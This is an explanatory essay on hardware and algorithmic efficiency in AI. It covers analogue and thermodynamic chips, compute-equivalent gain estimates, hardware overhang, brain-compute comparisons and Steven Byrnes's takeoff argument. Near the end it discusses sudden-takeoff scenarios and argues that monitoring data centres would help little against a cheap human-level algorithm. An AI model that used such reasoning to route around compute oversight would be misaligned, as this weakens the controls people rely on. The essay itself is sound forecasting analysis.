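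Other chips compute by letting a circuit settle. The Chinese company Anatrix says its AX100 solves a matrix equation in under 100 nanoseconds this way, according to Global Times' *Chinese firm unveils world’s first fully integrated analog chip* (2026). Thermodynamic chips also make use of random noise. If a circuit has energy U(x) in state x, noise makes it wander among its states, and it visits each with a probability proportional to

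e^(−U(x)/T)

where T is the strength of the noise. Engineers choose U so that likely states are useful answers, such as realistic images. A digital chip has to calculate each random step.

Three American start-ups are working on related ideas:

- Normal Computing built a circuit of eight coupled cells that inverted small matrices. It has since completed the design of a prototype chip, Fortune (2026) reports.
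- Extropic has built prototype circuits, but its best-known figure, 10,000 times less energy than a GPU on a simple image task, comes from a simulation.
- Unconventional AI wants to cut energy use 1,000-fold with coupled oscillators, according to TechNews' *新創公司打造全新振盪器運算架構，讓 AI 推論運算耗電量降低 1,000 倍* (2026). It introduced its first oscillator-based models in June 2026. In October it bought the chip company NeuReality to speed up development, KSL's *Unconventional AI buys Israeli chip startup NeuReality to speed product development* reports.

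### Mortal computation

Digital computing keeps software separate from hardware, so the same weights give the same results on any suitable chip. This requires precise circuits that use a lot of power. In 2022 Hinton suggested giving up this separation to save energy, an approach he called mortal computation. A network could learn on cheap, imprecise hardware and adapt to the quirks of its own circuits. Its weights would then be useless on any other device, so the computation "dies with the hardware", as *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes him.

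Backpropagation is a poor way to train such a device. It needs exact knowledge of the forward pass, as *Extending the Forward Forward Algorithm* (2023) explains, and nobody knows exactly what an uneven analogue circuit computes. Hinton's alternative, the forward-forward algorithm, replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass. The network sees positive examples, such as an image with its correct label written into it, and negative ones, such as the same image with a wrong label. Each layer has a "goodness", the sum of the squares of its outputs y, and estimates the probability that an example is positive as

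p = σ(Σ yⱼ² − θ)

where θ is a threshold. With ReLU units, the weight from input xᵢ to an active unit j then changes as follows, where η sets the step size:

- positive example: Δwᵢⱼ = 2η(1 − p)yⱼxᵢ
- negative example: Δwᵢⱼ = −2ηp yⱼxᵢ

All these quantities are available within the layer, so no error signal has to travel back through the network. The network scales each layer's outputs to a fixed length before passing them on, so that the next layer cannot simply reuse the previous layer's goodness. To classify an image, the network tries every label and picks the one with the highest total goodness.

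Hinton's forward-forward network misread 1.36% of handwritten digits, about the same as a similar network trained by backpropagation, but training took about three times as many passes over the data. On CIFAR-10, its best error rate was 41%, compared with 37% for backpropagation. *Extending the Forward Forward Algorithm* repeated the digit experiment and applied the method to film reviews. These were small tests on digital computers, so they show that the method can learn but not that it would save energy or work for large models.

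Copying weights is a bigger commercial problem. DeepSeek's V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours to train, or about 320 years on one chip. Training finishes in weeks because thousands of chips work on the same weights and combine their changes, and the company can then load the trained weights onto as many chips as it needs. Mortal devices could do neither. One device could teach another through examples of its answers, but each new device would have to be trained separately, and its weights would be lost if it broke.

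IBM and Mythic avoid this by training on digital computers and copying the weights to analogue chips. They have to make the chips uniform enough for the same weights to work on all of them, which gives up some of the saving Hinton hoped for. A learning method that worked well only on mortal hardware would have a hard time winning the hardware lottery. Researchers could not download someone else's trained model to check or improve it, and a company would have to pay for training again for every device it sold.

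## How much more have better algorithms got from the same hardware?

Neuromorphic and analogue chips have gained little ground on GPUs, but the algorithms that run on ordinary chips have improved greatly. For language models, estimates of the improvement over about a decade range from under 100 times to 22,000 times. The estimates differ so widely partly because some improvements help far more in large training runs than in small ones.

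### Compute-equivalent gain

The usual measure is compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the training computation needed to match an old method's performance. Tom Davidson and colleagues introduced the term in 2023. If an old method needs 10²⁰ FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new one needs 10¹⁹, the gain is 10.

One number is enough only if the gain is the same at every scale. A language model's loss usually falls as a power of the training compute C, towards a floor that no method can beat because text is partly unpredictable. Counting only the loss above the floor, suppose two methods follow

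- old method: L = pC^(−a)
- new method: L = qC^(−b)

To match the old method at compute C, the new one needs an amount C′ for which qC′^(−b) = pC^(−a). Solving for C′ and dividing gives

gain = C/C′ = (p/q)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)

The gain is constant if a and b are equal, and grows with C if b is greater than a. If a/b is 0.9, the gain grows as C^0.1, so ten orders of magnitude more compute raise it tenfold. The gain can also start below 1, so that the new method is worse in small runs but overtakes the old one in larger runs.

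The gain from this kind of improvement depends on scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture-of-experts design multiplies effective compute by 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and by 4 at 10²⁵ FLOP. An exponent ratio of about 0.9 would produce these gains.

### Counting operations in vision and language

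Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, counted the operations needed to train successive image networks to AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet. They multiplied the operations per image by the number of images and the number of passes over them. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. It needed half as many operations per pass and 22 times fewer passes.

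This is a fairly direct measurement, since Hernandez and Brown trained most of the networks themselves, but it depends on some arbitrary choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and stopping it there would have reduced the gain from 44-fold to 30-fold. Changing how quickly the training steps shrank often made the newer networks look two to four times more efficient.

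Language models are harder to compare, because nobody trained the early designs at anything like modern scale. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used statistics instead. They collected published results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted variants of the formula

L = A/(Ne^(gt))^α + B/(De^(ht))^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and t the time in years. Progress at the rates g and h has the same effect as steadily adding parameters and data. Training compute is proportional to N times D, so the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2/(g + h) years. The best fit gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

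The 22,000-fold figure comes from extending this trend from 2014 to 2023. Over the same years, the physical compute in large training runs grew about a million-fold. The 22,000-fold estimate is very uncertain because small differences in the halving time compound. Over nine years, a halving time of 14.3 months gives about a 190-fold gain, while 4.5 months gives a 17-million-fold gain. Ho and colleagues note that they never directly observed even a 10,000-fold gain in their data.

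Their formula also assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI, where several of the researchers worked, has since taken this objection seriously in an essay that cites Parker Whitfill's argument that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

### Taking a transformer apart

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They took a modern transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, swapped one part at a time for an alternative, usually an older one, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

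| Newer choice | Gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising numbers before each block of the network instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word order | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function instead of GELU | 1.17 |
| Newer schedules for changing the step size during training | under 1.05 |

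The gains overlap, so multiplying them overstates the total. For four changes made since 2017, multiplying the separate gains gave 3.55x, but the measured combined gain was 1.33x. Going from an LSTM to the modern transformer gave 7.9x instead of the predicted 21.7x.

Some improvements were too hard to test at this size, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other papers, which put the gain at about 2 times for mixture-of-experts models, 3 times for better data and 1.6 times for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying all three by 7.9 gives 76, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

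They looked for the rest by training networks of different sizes, from 1.6 million parameters up to 29 million for transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs. As compute (C) increased, the LSTM's loss above the floor fell as C^(−0.067) and the modern transformer's as C^(−0.093). The ratio of the exponents is 0.72, so the transformer's gain over the LSTM should grow as C^0.28, or nearly double with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute.

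| Point of comparison | Transformer's gain over the LSTM |
|---|---|
| Loss of 3.4 above the floor | 7.9 |
| Loss of 2.5 above the floor | 29 |
| Compute typical of 2017 (extrapolated) | about 77 |

The LSTM needs about 100 times as much compute to reach a loss of 2.5 as to reach 3.4. These results count operations, so they exclude the additional gain from the transformer's better fit to GPUs. Refinements to the transformer since 2017 have barely changed its scaling exponent, which was 0.089 for an early-style version.

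The second scale-dependent change was a correction to how developers divided compute between model size and training data. Training takes about 6ND FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so the same compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute on a larger model. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla and found that model size and data should grow about equally. By the formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive, the correction improves compute efficiency by a factor of only 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP but 18 at 10²⁴, so developers lost little by the mistake until their training runs became very large.

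The table shows the reconstructed gain for a 2023 training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Because the gains multiply, each share is a share of the logarithm of the total gain.

| Change | Gain | Share of log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla's division of compute | 3.7 | 16% |
| All the changes that did not depend on scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

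The two scale-dependent changes together make up 88% of the log gain. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. The gap could come from better data, many small untested improvements, or errors in either estimate.

### How far to trust the reconstruction

The LSTM runs used less than about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the total depends on extending a straight line across five more orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's essay calls this "heroically extrapolating". Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, and got totals from 485 to 35,860. An earlier version of the study put the total at 6,930, a figure that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still uses.

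The LSTM may also have been tuned less well. Researchers have spent years working out how to scale transformers and have published very little on scaling LSTMs, so better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap. But the experiments used texts of only 128 tokens, and longer texts might widen the gap because transformers are particularly good at using distant words.

The direction of the result seems more reliable than its size. It agrees with earlier work on speech models, which also found that transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs. The result also suggests that much of the progress Ho and colleagues measured came from building bigger models. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, imagines a world in which developers switch from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then only scale up, without inventing anything new. The transformer's lead over the LSTM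 would keep growing, and that growth would appear in the statistics as steady algorithmic progress.

The choice of baseline matters for the same reason. Gundlach and colleagues project that the gain from ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays constant at a factor of 2 when measured against ordinary transformers.

At small scale, algorithms may have improved more slowly than chips. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms became perhaps 20 times more efficient at 10¹⁶ FLOP, compared with a 32-fold gain from a decade of Moore's law, the doubling of hardware performance about every two years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found methods that favour large runs because they expected to do such runs. With a fixed supply of compute, they might have looked for other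 methods.

### The same methods at two sizes

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested individual methods on versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They expected some methods to help at any size, but expected sparse attention and multi-query attention to help only at large scale. Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones, and multi-query attention shares keys and values between heads to shrink the KV cache.

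| Method | Gain at 50 million | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, with FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sparse and multi-query attention became less harmful in the larger model, as Sanderson and colleagues predicted, but neither reached a gain of 1. More surprisingly, the combined gain from the first group, which they had classed as independent of compute, fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the runs stopped after 50,000 of the roughly 600,000 steps in full training. Still, a small experiment can evidently overstate a method's value as well as understate it.

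Their estimate for the transformer itself, 20 to 50 times, is weaker. It compares single transformers with an ensemble of several convolutional networks working together, and it uses the 2017 translation figures, which measure chip time instead of operations actually done.

### How much of the progress is better data?

Compute-equivalent gain also rises when developers find better training text. According to Epoch AI's essay, this is the main source of recent progress. The essay's rough guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate it should be about a million times more efficient. The two models' training data looks different enough to explain such a gap, but their designs do not.

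*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) compares Llama 2, which was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, with Qwen3, which was trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Qwen3 is much better at the tasks people test, though Llama 2 probably retains more about obscure forum posts from 2008, which no benchmark measures.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tried to separate the effects of better models and better data. For models, they compared GPT-2 with OLMo 2, an open transformer with newer components. For data, they compared OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to, with UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection filtered by a trained classifier. Most of the gain came from the better data, but Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that work on models mattered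 much less. Both of their models are transformers, so the comparison leaves out the largest algorithmic change, the switch to transformers.

Byrnes also gives data the largest share of the savings in nanochat, a small language model that Andrej Karpathy built to match GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019 and nanochat cost $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests this breakdown:

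- better data: 8 times
- cheaper hardware: 6 times
- better learning algorithms: 5 times
- better use of the hardware, through kernels and similar work: 2.5 times

Byrnes's factors are guesses chosen to fit the total, and he says he has never trained a language model. But his distinction between better learning algorithms and better use of hardware is useful. Utilisation cannot exceed 100% and a number cannot take less than one bit, so gains from better use of hardware are limited on any given chip. Byrnes thinks an early, careless program might have room for a 20-fold improvement, and one that engineers have already spent some months on about threefold. He estimates that better learning algorithms have added perhaps a 10-fold gain since 2018, on top of the gain from the transformer.

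Data is a less convincing explanation for the 22,000-fold figure. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predicted Wikipedia and newspaper text, and practice at multiple-choice questions does little to improve such predictions. But their method cannot separate better data from better use of it. A gain of thousands of times since the LSTM seems plausible for language prediction at the largest scales, and most of it probably comes from the transformer. Better data probably matters more for performance on tests than any algorithm since then.

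Some methods are also trade secrets. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that progress common to all developers made training 7.5 times as efficient over the period it covers, while compute in the largest runs grew nearly 5,000-fold. But some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. All sources of progress combined cut the compute required for modest capabilities by a factor of up to 8,000.

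Almost all these estimates stop in 2025 or earlier, and progress has since sped up. OpenAI recently published the losses of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Bigger training runs, better data and better algorithms all lower the loss, so the curve alone cannot show which of them caused the acceleration.

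### Modern chess programs on old computers

Chess allows a more direct test, because researchers can slow a modern program to the speed of an old computer. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) did this with Stockfish 8, a 2016 program that searches through possible moves without a neural network. The experiment limited how many positions Stockfish could examine, to match the speed of older machines, and rated its play in games against older programs and slower copies of itself.

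Stockfish reached a rating of 2,850, about the same as world champion Garry Kasparov's, at the speed of a 100 MHz Intel 486 from 1994. IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 chess chips, didn't beat Kasparov until 1997. The table compares Stockfish with programs of the time. The two Sargon ratings come from the Computer History Museum's *Micros Become Masters*, and the rating for Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, comes from *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021).

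| Program | Computer | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sargon, 1980 | Z80 microcomputer | 1,736 |
| Sargon V, 1991 | IBM PC/AT | 2,276 |
| Rebel 6 | 90 MHz Pentium | 2,415 |
| Stockfish 8 | 100 MHz 486 (simulated) | 2,850 |
| Stockfish 8 | PC of 2019 | about 3,400 |

A player with a lead of d rating points should score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the available points. Stockfish's 435-point lead over Rebel therefore corresponds to a score of 92%, on roughly comparable computers. This is approximate because the ratings come from different lists. The simulation also gave Stockfish as much memory as it has today, which slightly inflates its rating.

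*Measuring hardware overhang* estimates that the newer software was worth ten years of hardware progress, or 100 to 1,000 times as much compute. The benefit shrinks on still slower machines, such as the 386 computers of the 1980s, so chess algorithms are scale-dependent too. The neural-network engine Leela Chess Zero needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000 on an old processor, and the larger versions of its network might not run on such a processor at all.

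The reverse test gives a smaller figure for a shorter period. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* found that Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13, from 2021, so algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 19 months. Good desktop processors became only about eight times as fast at running Stockfish in those years, and the paper attributes 50–70% of the rating gain to better algorithms. The test used only games of 30 seconds or less.

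Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran such a test on actual old hardware, as Ho and colleagues recount. They used programs for SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Programs from 2019 running on computers from 1999 solved about as many problems as programs from the early 2000s running on computers from 2019, so twenty years of better algorithms helped about as much as twenty years of better chips.

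Both cases show that better software alone can make an existing computer far more capable. But chess and SAT programs fit easily into an old PC's memory, while a modern language model would be too large, no matter how efficient its arithmetic.

### When fewer operations do not save time

Most of these estimates measure savings in operations, which can differ from savings in time or money. FlashAttention, for example, has a compute-equivalent gain of about 1 because it does not help a model learn more from each operation, but it cut the larger model's training time from 484 to 320 minutes in tests by Sanderson and colleagues. Hernandez and Brown report that the operations needed to match ResNet-50, a well-known image network, had fallen about tenfold, while entrants in a public contest cut the cost of training to that level from $2,323 to $12.60, or 184-fold. Much of the difference came from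 cheaper chips and better utilisation.

The opposite can also happen, and matrix multiplication is the clearest case. The ordinary method takes n³ multiplications for two n-by-n matrices. If each matrix is cut into four blocks, that method multiplies eight pairs of blocks. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, though it needs more additions. Applying his method again within each block, and then within ever smaller blocks, reduces the total to about n^2.81. Later methods lowered the exponent to about 2.37 by 2024, and many mathematicians expected the limit to be 2.

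In October 2026 OpenAI published a method for multiplying matrices with an exponent of 9/4, and several mathematicians then proved in their own ways that 9/4 can be reached, as Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Shpilka (2026) sets out the steps of such a method in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. In November OpenAI published a proof that the limit is exactly 9/4, so no method can have a lower exponent. It wrote the result in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs.

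For n = 16,384, n³ divided by n^2.25 is about 1,450. A saving in time that large would transform AI, but the ratio leaves out constant factors, which can be huge, and the time it takes to move data. The proof also shows that any method needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications, so at this size none can reduce the number of multiplications by more than a factor of about 2,900.

Maier says the result "would not change practical computing", because it concerns how the number of operations grows as matrices get ever larger. Weinstein (2026) writes in *Will fast matrix multiplication ever be practical?* that even the older fast methods still struggle to beat the ordinary method in everyday computing.

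One reason is that the theory counts only multiplications. "The additions sort of disappear," the computer scientist Chris Umans says in Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021). On a GPU, the additions still take time. At its peak speed, an H100 multiplies two 16-bit matrices with 16,384 rows and columns in 8.9 milliseconds. One round of Strassen's method removes an eighth of the multiplication, which saves 1.1 milliseconds, but it also needs 18 additions of blocks with 8,192 rows and columns. Each addition takes 0.12 milliseconds to read two blocks from memory and write one. Together the additions take 2.2 milliseconds, twice the time saved on multiplication.

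The time saved grows as n³ and the time spent on additions as n², so on these figures Strassen's method starts to save time overall at about 32,000 rows. A kernel that added the blocks while loading them for multiplication would lower that threshold, and faster arithmetic raises it unless memory bandwidth increases in proportion.

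## Could a new algorithm suddenly make existing chips far more capable?

Making and running more chips requires factories, memory and electricity, but a new algorithm can spread as fast as people can copy a program and train a model with it. Past efficiency gains mostly built up over years, while companies kept adding chips. Software alone could cause a sudden takeoff only if a very large improvement arrived within months and enough suitable chips were already in place.

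In a hardware overhang, enough chips to run many powerful AI systems exist before the software does. In the opposite case, according to AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang*, the software arrives while hardware is still expensive, so powerful systems stay rare for a while.

### Copies, capability and spare chips

People use the term for at least three situations:

- a developer can run a huge number of copies of one powerful system
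- a new method gets much more capability out of the same chips
- a developer can buy, rent or divert chips that others use for something else

In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate that the chips made from 2025 to 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on the best current models. Working day and night, these agents would put in as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. If the chips ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, they could support about 1.9 billion agents. The estimate assumes that all the chips run agents. How big a shock this causes depends on whether the agents improve a little with each release or overtake human experts all at once.

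Spare chips matter less than one might expect. Companies had bought AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of how much computing power each developer used, from 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI down to 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The five largest developers together used 6.1 million.

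If OpenAI had taken over every AI chip then running, it would have had about nine times as many chips. But its computing power had been growing fourfold a year, and at that rate it would grow ninefold in about nineteen months. OpenAI could also have moved chips from serving customers to research. Each used about half of its computing power in 2025, so moving all of the customer-serving chips would only have doubled what its researchers had.

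Few of the other chips are likely to be idle. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply, and the price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Five companies own 71% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, and two of them, Google and Meta, run rival laboratories. But rivals sometimes rent out their chips. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic a whole data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, plus part of another, for up to $15 billion a year.

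Chip factories could also switch from phone chips to AI chips. When the AI safety researchers Greenblatt and Mallen considered this, AI chips took up only about 15% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, which left room for a sixfold increase. But Li and Bye find that high-bandwidth memory now limits production, and factories for phone processors don't make it. Buying and diverting chips might therefore give one developer ten times as much computing power, but this would take time, and a larger jump would have to come from the algorithm.

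### How many brains could existing chips run?

The brain is a useful yardstick because it shows that some algorithm reaches human ability with a limited amount of computation. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, tried to estimate that amount after consulting more than 30 experts. The main method counts the signals that neurons send each other:

- the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses
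- a neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes cross a synapse every second
- modelling the effect of each spike takes 1 to 100 FLOP

Multiplying these gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith argues that learning and the brain's other signals probably don't add much. He thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance the task needs more than 10²¹.

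Other estimates scale up from the retina to the whole brain. Neural networks trained to imitate the retina give a figure of 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. An older estimate, which assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. All these figures estimate how much computation would be enough to match the brain. A well-designed algorithm might need less, because evolution had to keep the brain small and energy-efficient and could not start again from scratch.

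The table compares Carlsmith's figures with the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025. It assumes 16-bit arithmetic and ignores memory. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16 bits, and with 8-bit numbers it would do twice as many operations per second.

| FLOP/s per brain | Chips per brain at full utilisation | Chips per brain at 1% | Brains in total at full utilisation | Brains in total at 1% |
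|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 0.01 | 1 | 1.6 billion | 16 million |
| 10¹⁵ | 1 | 100 | 16 million | 160,000 |
| 10¹⁷ | 100 | 10,000 | 160,000 | 1,600 |
| 10²¹ | 1 million | 100 million | 16 | none |

The stock has grown a lot since then. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power sold per quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Since the stock tripled in 2025, this implies sales of about 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and a total of about 50 million by the end of the year. You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* reports that Broadcom alone shipped Google TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter. If installation takes three months, the totals in the table should now be about two and a half times as large. This correction is small compared with the ten-thousandfold range in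 Carlsmith's estimate.

Memory changes the answer more. If each synapse takes one byte, a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses needs 100 terabytes, which would fill 1,250 chips with 80 gigabytes each. The 16 million chips could then hold only about 12,800 separate brains, even if each one needed very little arithmetic. With 10¹⁵ synapses per brain, they could hold about 1,280.

Copies with identical weights could share that memory. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to run one copy, 1,250 chips at full speed could store one set of weights and run 1,250 copies of it, much as one language model now serves many users. But a brain changes its synapses as it learns. If every copy kept learning this way, each would need its own weights, and the chips could no longer load a weight once and use it for many copies. A system that learned continually could therefore be harder to run in large numbers than today's models.

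Poor hardware fit could waste even more computing power. If a program simulates the brain in one-millisecond steps and each neuron fires once a second, only one synapse in a thousand has a spike to process at any step, but an H100's matrix units cannot skip scattered zeros. Multiplying by every synapse at every step would take 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, 200 times the central estimate. An H100 also needs 24 milliseconds to read its whole memory, so running the simulation in real time would take about 30,000 chips instead of 1,250. At that rate, the 16 million chips could run only about 530 brains, compared with 16 million if the fit were perfect and there were no memory limit.

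A better algorithm would not have to copy the brain synapse by synapse. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights, at a byte each, would fit on 35 chips. But FLOP/s alone is a poor measure of what a chip can run. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures H100-equivalents only by peak 8-bit operations. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) presents a newer index that also accounts for memory and the links between chips. By this index, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit operations (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*).

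Carlsmith warns that training a system can take far more computation than running it, but a brain's activity over a lifetime includes its learning. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, thirty years of brain activity equals 263,000 H100-hours at full utilisation, less than a tenth of the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek used to train V3. At 1% utilisation, it equals 26 million hours, or nine times V3's training. OpenAI's research chips at the end of 2025 could have done the larger amount of work in about 30 hours, if it could be split among them. So if someone found an algorithm that learned as efficiently as a person does, a large laboratory would probably have enough chips to train it. This estimate leaves out whatever evolution built into the brain before birth.

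### Which algorithms could spread at once?

A new method can save operations and still waste the chip. Its real gain in speed is

(old operations ÷ new operations) × (new utilisation ÷ old utilisation)

Suppose the old method runs at 40% utilisation and the new one needs 10,000 times fewer operations but runs at only 1%. The chip would still finish the job 250 times sooner with the new method, despite its poor fit.

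An algorithm made of large matrix multiplications could deliver nearly its whole gain at once. Developers would still have to write the program and train a new model, but they have large clusters for the training and AI to help write the kernels. In the example with the gain of 250, the algorithm fits existing chips poorly, so the remaining factor of 40 would come later, as programmers wrote better kernels or engineers changed the chips. Poor fit therefore delays part of a very large improvement, which makes takeoff more gradual.

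Some methods might not run usefully on present chips because they need, for instance, analogue circuits or far more memory beside the arithmetic units. Even a quick schedule for a new chip, like the one reported for OpenAI's Jalapeño, is nine months. At the recent rate of growth, manufacturers would then need about nine more months to produce as much computing power as all earlier chips combined. A new kind of chip would therefore need at least about eighteen months to match the existing stock, even if every manufacturer switched to it immediately. Three or four years seems more realistic, because a company has to raise money for an unproven idea and may need new factories as well. In that time, competitors and governments would see the change coming.

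### Have researchers already found the GPU-friendly ideas?

Researchers have spent more than fifteen years looking for methods that work well on GPUs, and they may have found most of the easy ones. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that refinements to the transformer since 2017 have barely changed how quickly its loss falls with scale, even though thousands of people have had strong reasons to improve it.

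But this search could miss useful methods. A method that helps only in very large runs looks useless in a small test, and few laboratories could afford large runs until recently. Some ideas also looked unsuitable for GPUs until somebody rewrote them. Linear recurrence, for example, trailed attention for years before better gates, the delta rule and matrix-based kernels made it competitive. Each increase in computing power lets researchers test more such ideas, and AI-written kernels make the tests cheaper.

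The next large improvement will more likely than not suit GPUs, because researchers run nearly all their experiments on them. Ideas that suit GPUs badly have had much less attention, so bigger surprises may remain among them, but those would spread more slowly. The most abrupt takeoff would require an algorithm that suits existing chips well and that researchers have overlooked. Fifteen years of searching makes such an algorithm less likely but doesn't rule it out.

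### Byrnes's brain in a box

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, expects a new algorithm to make existing chips far more capable. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he guesses that human-level AI will need about one gaming GPU, both to train from scratch and to run at human speed. By his estimate, training it would take a thousandth of the computation used to train the language models of 2022.

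Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the folded outer part of the brain. It has some 100 million similar units, each with about six layers, and he thinks it runs more or less the same learning algorithm throughout. The instructions for building the whole brain have to fit in the genome, which is small. Humans went from living on the savannah to farming, doing science and building rockets without any change in the brain's design. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core that large language models lack. In his view, developers make up for its absence with enormous amounts of computation and engineering.

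Byrnes also expects that getting from the first impressive version to superintelligence will take very little work, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario by other forecasters, assumes millions. AI would not need to improve itself for this to happen quickly. A person can learn to fly a new kind of drone without anyone redesigning their brain, and Byrnes thinks one AI design could learn any job in the same way. Tens of thousands of groups could afford to train such a system, so monitoring large data centres would help only a little.

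One objection is that someone would have found such a valuable algorithm by now. Byrnes admits that sudden breakthroughs like this are rare, but points to a few simple ideas that came surprisingly late, such as wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem that was still unsolved when he wrote, despite a $1 million prize. That example does show that a large reward can fail to produce an idea. Another objection is that AI systems, not people, will discover the new method. Byrnes expects language models to be just another useful research tool, like Google or PyTorch, and he worries more about what follows the discovery than about who makes it.

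In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), Byrnes withdraws his earlier prediction that language models would "plateau", since even chess programs keep getting better at chess. He says he would once have been surprised by how much language models can now do. He still thinks they struggle more the further they get from their training data, and still expects a different kind of AI to overtake them.

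The genome argument is good evidence that a compact learning algorithm exists, but much weaker evidence about the chips it needs, because a short program can use a huge amount of memory. A high-end gaming card has about a fifth of an H100's speed on 16-bit numbers, which is within Carlsmith's range for the brain. But it has only 32 gigabytes of memory, or one byte for every 3,125 synapses, even on the low estimate of 10¹⁴ synapses. Byrnes's guess therefore requires most of the detail in the synapses to be unnecessary. It also requires a program that runs well on a GPU, but the brain keeps its memory beside its processing and leaves most of its neurons silent at any moment, a design that suits GPUs badly.

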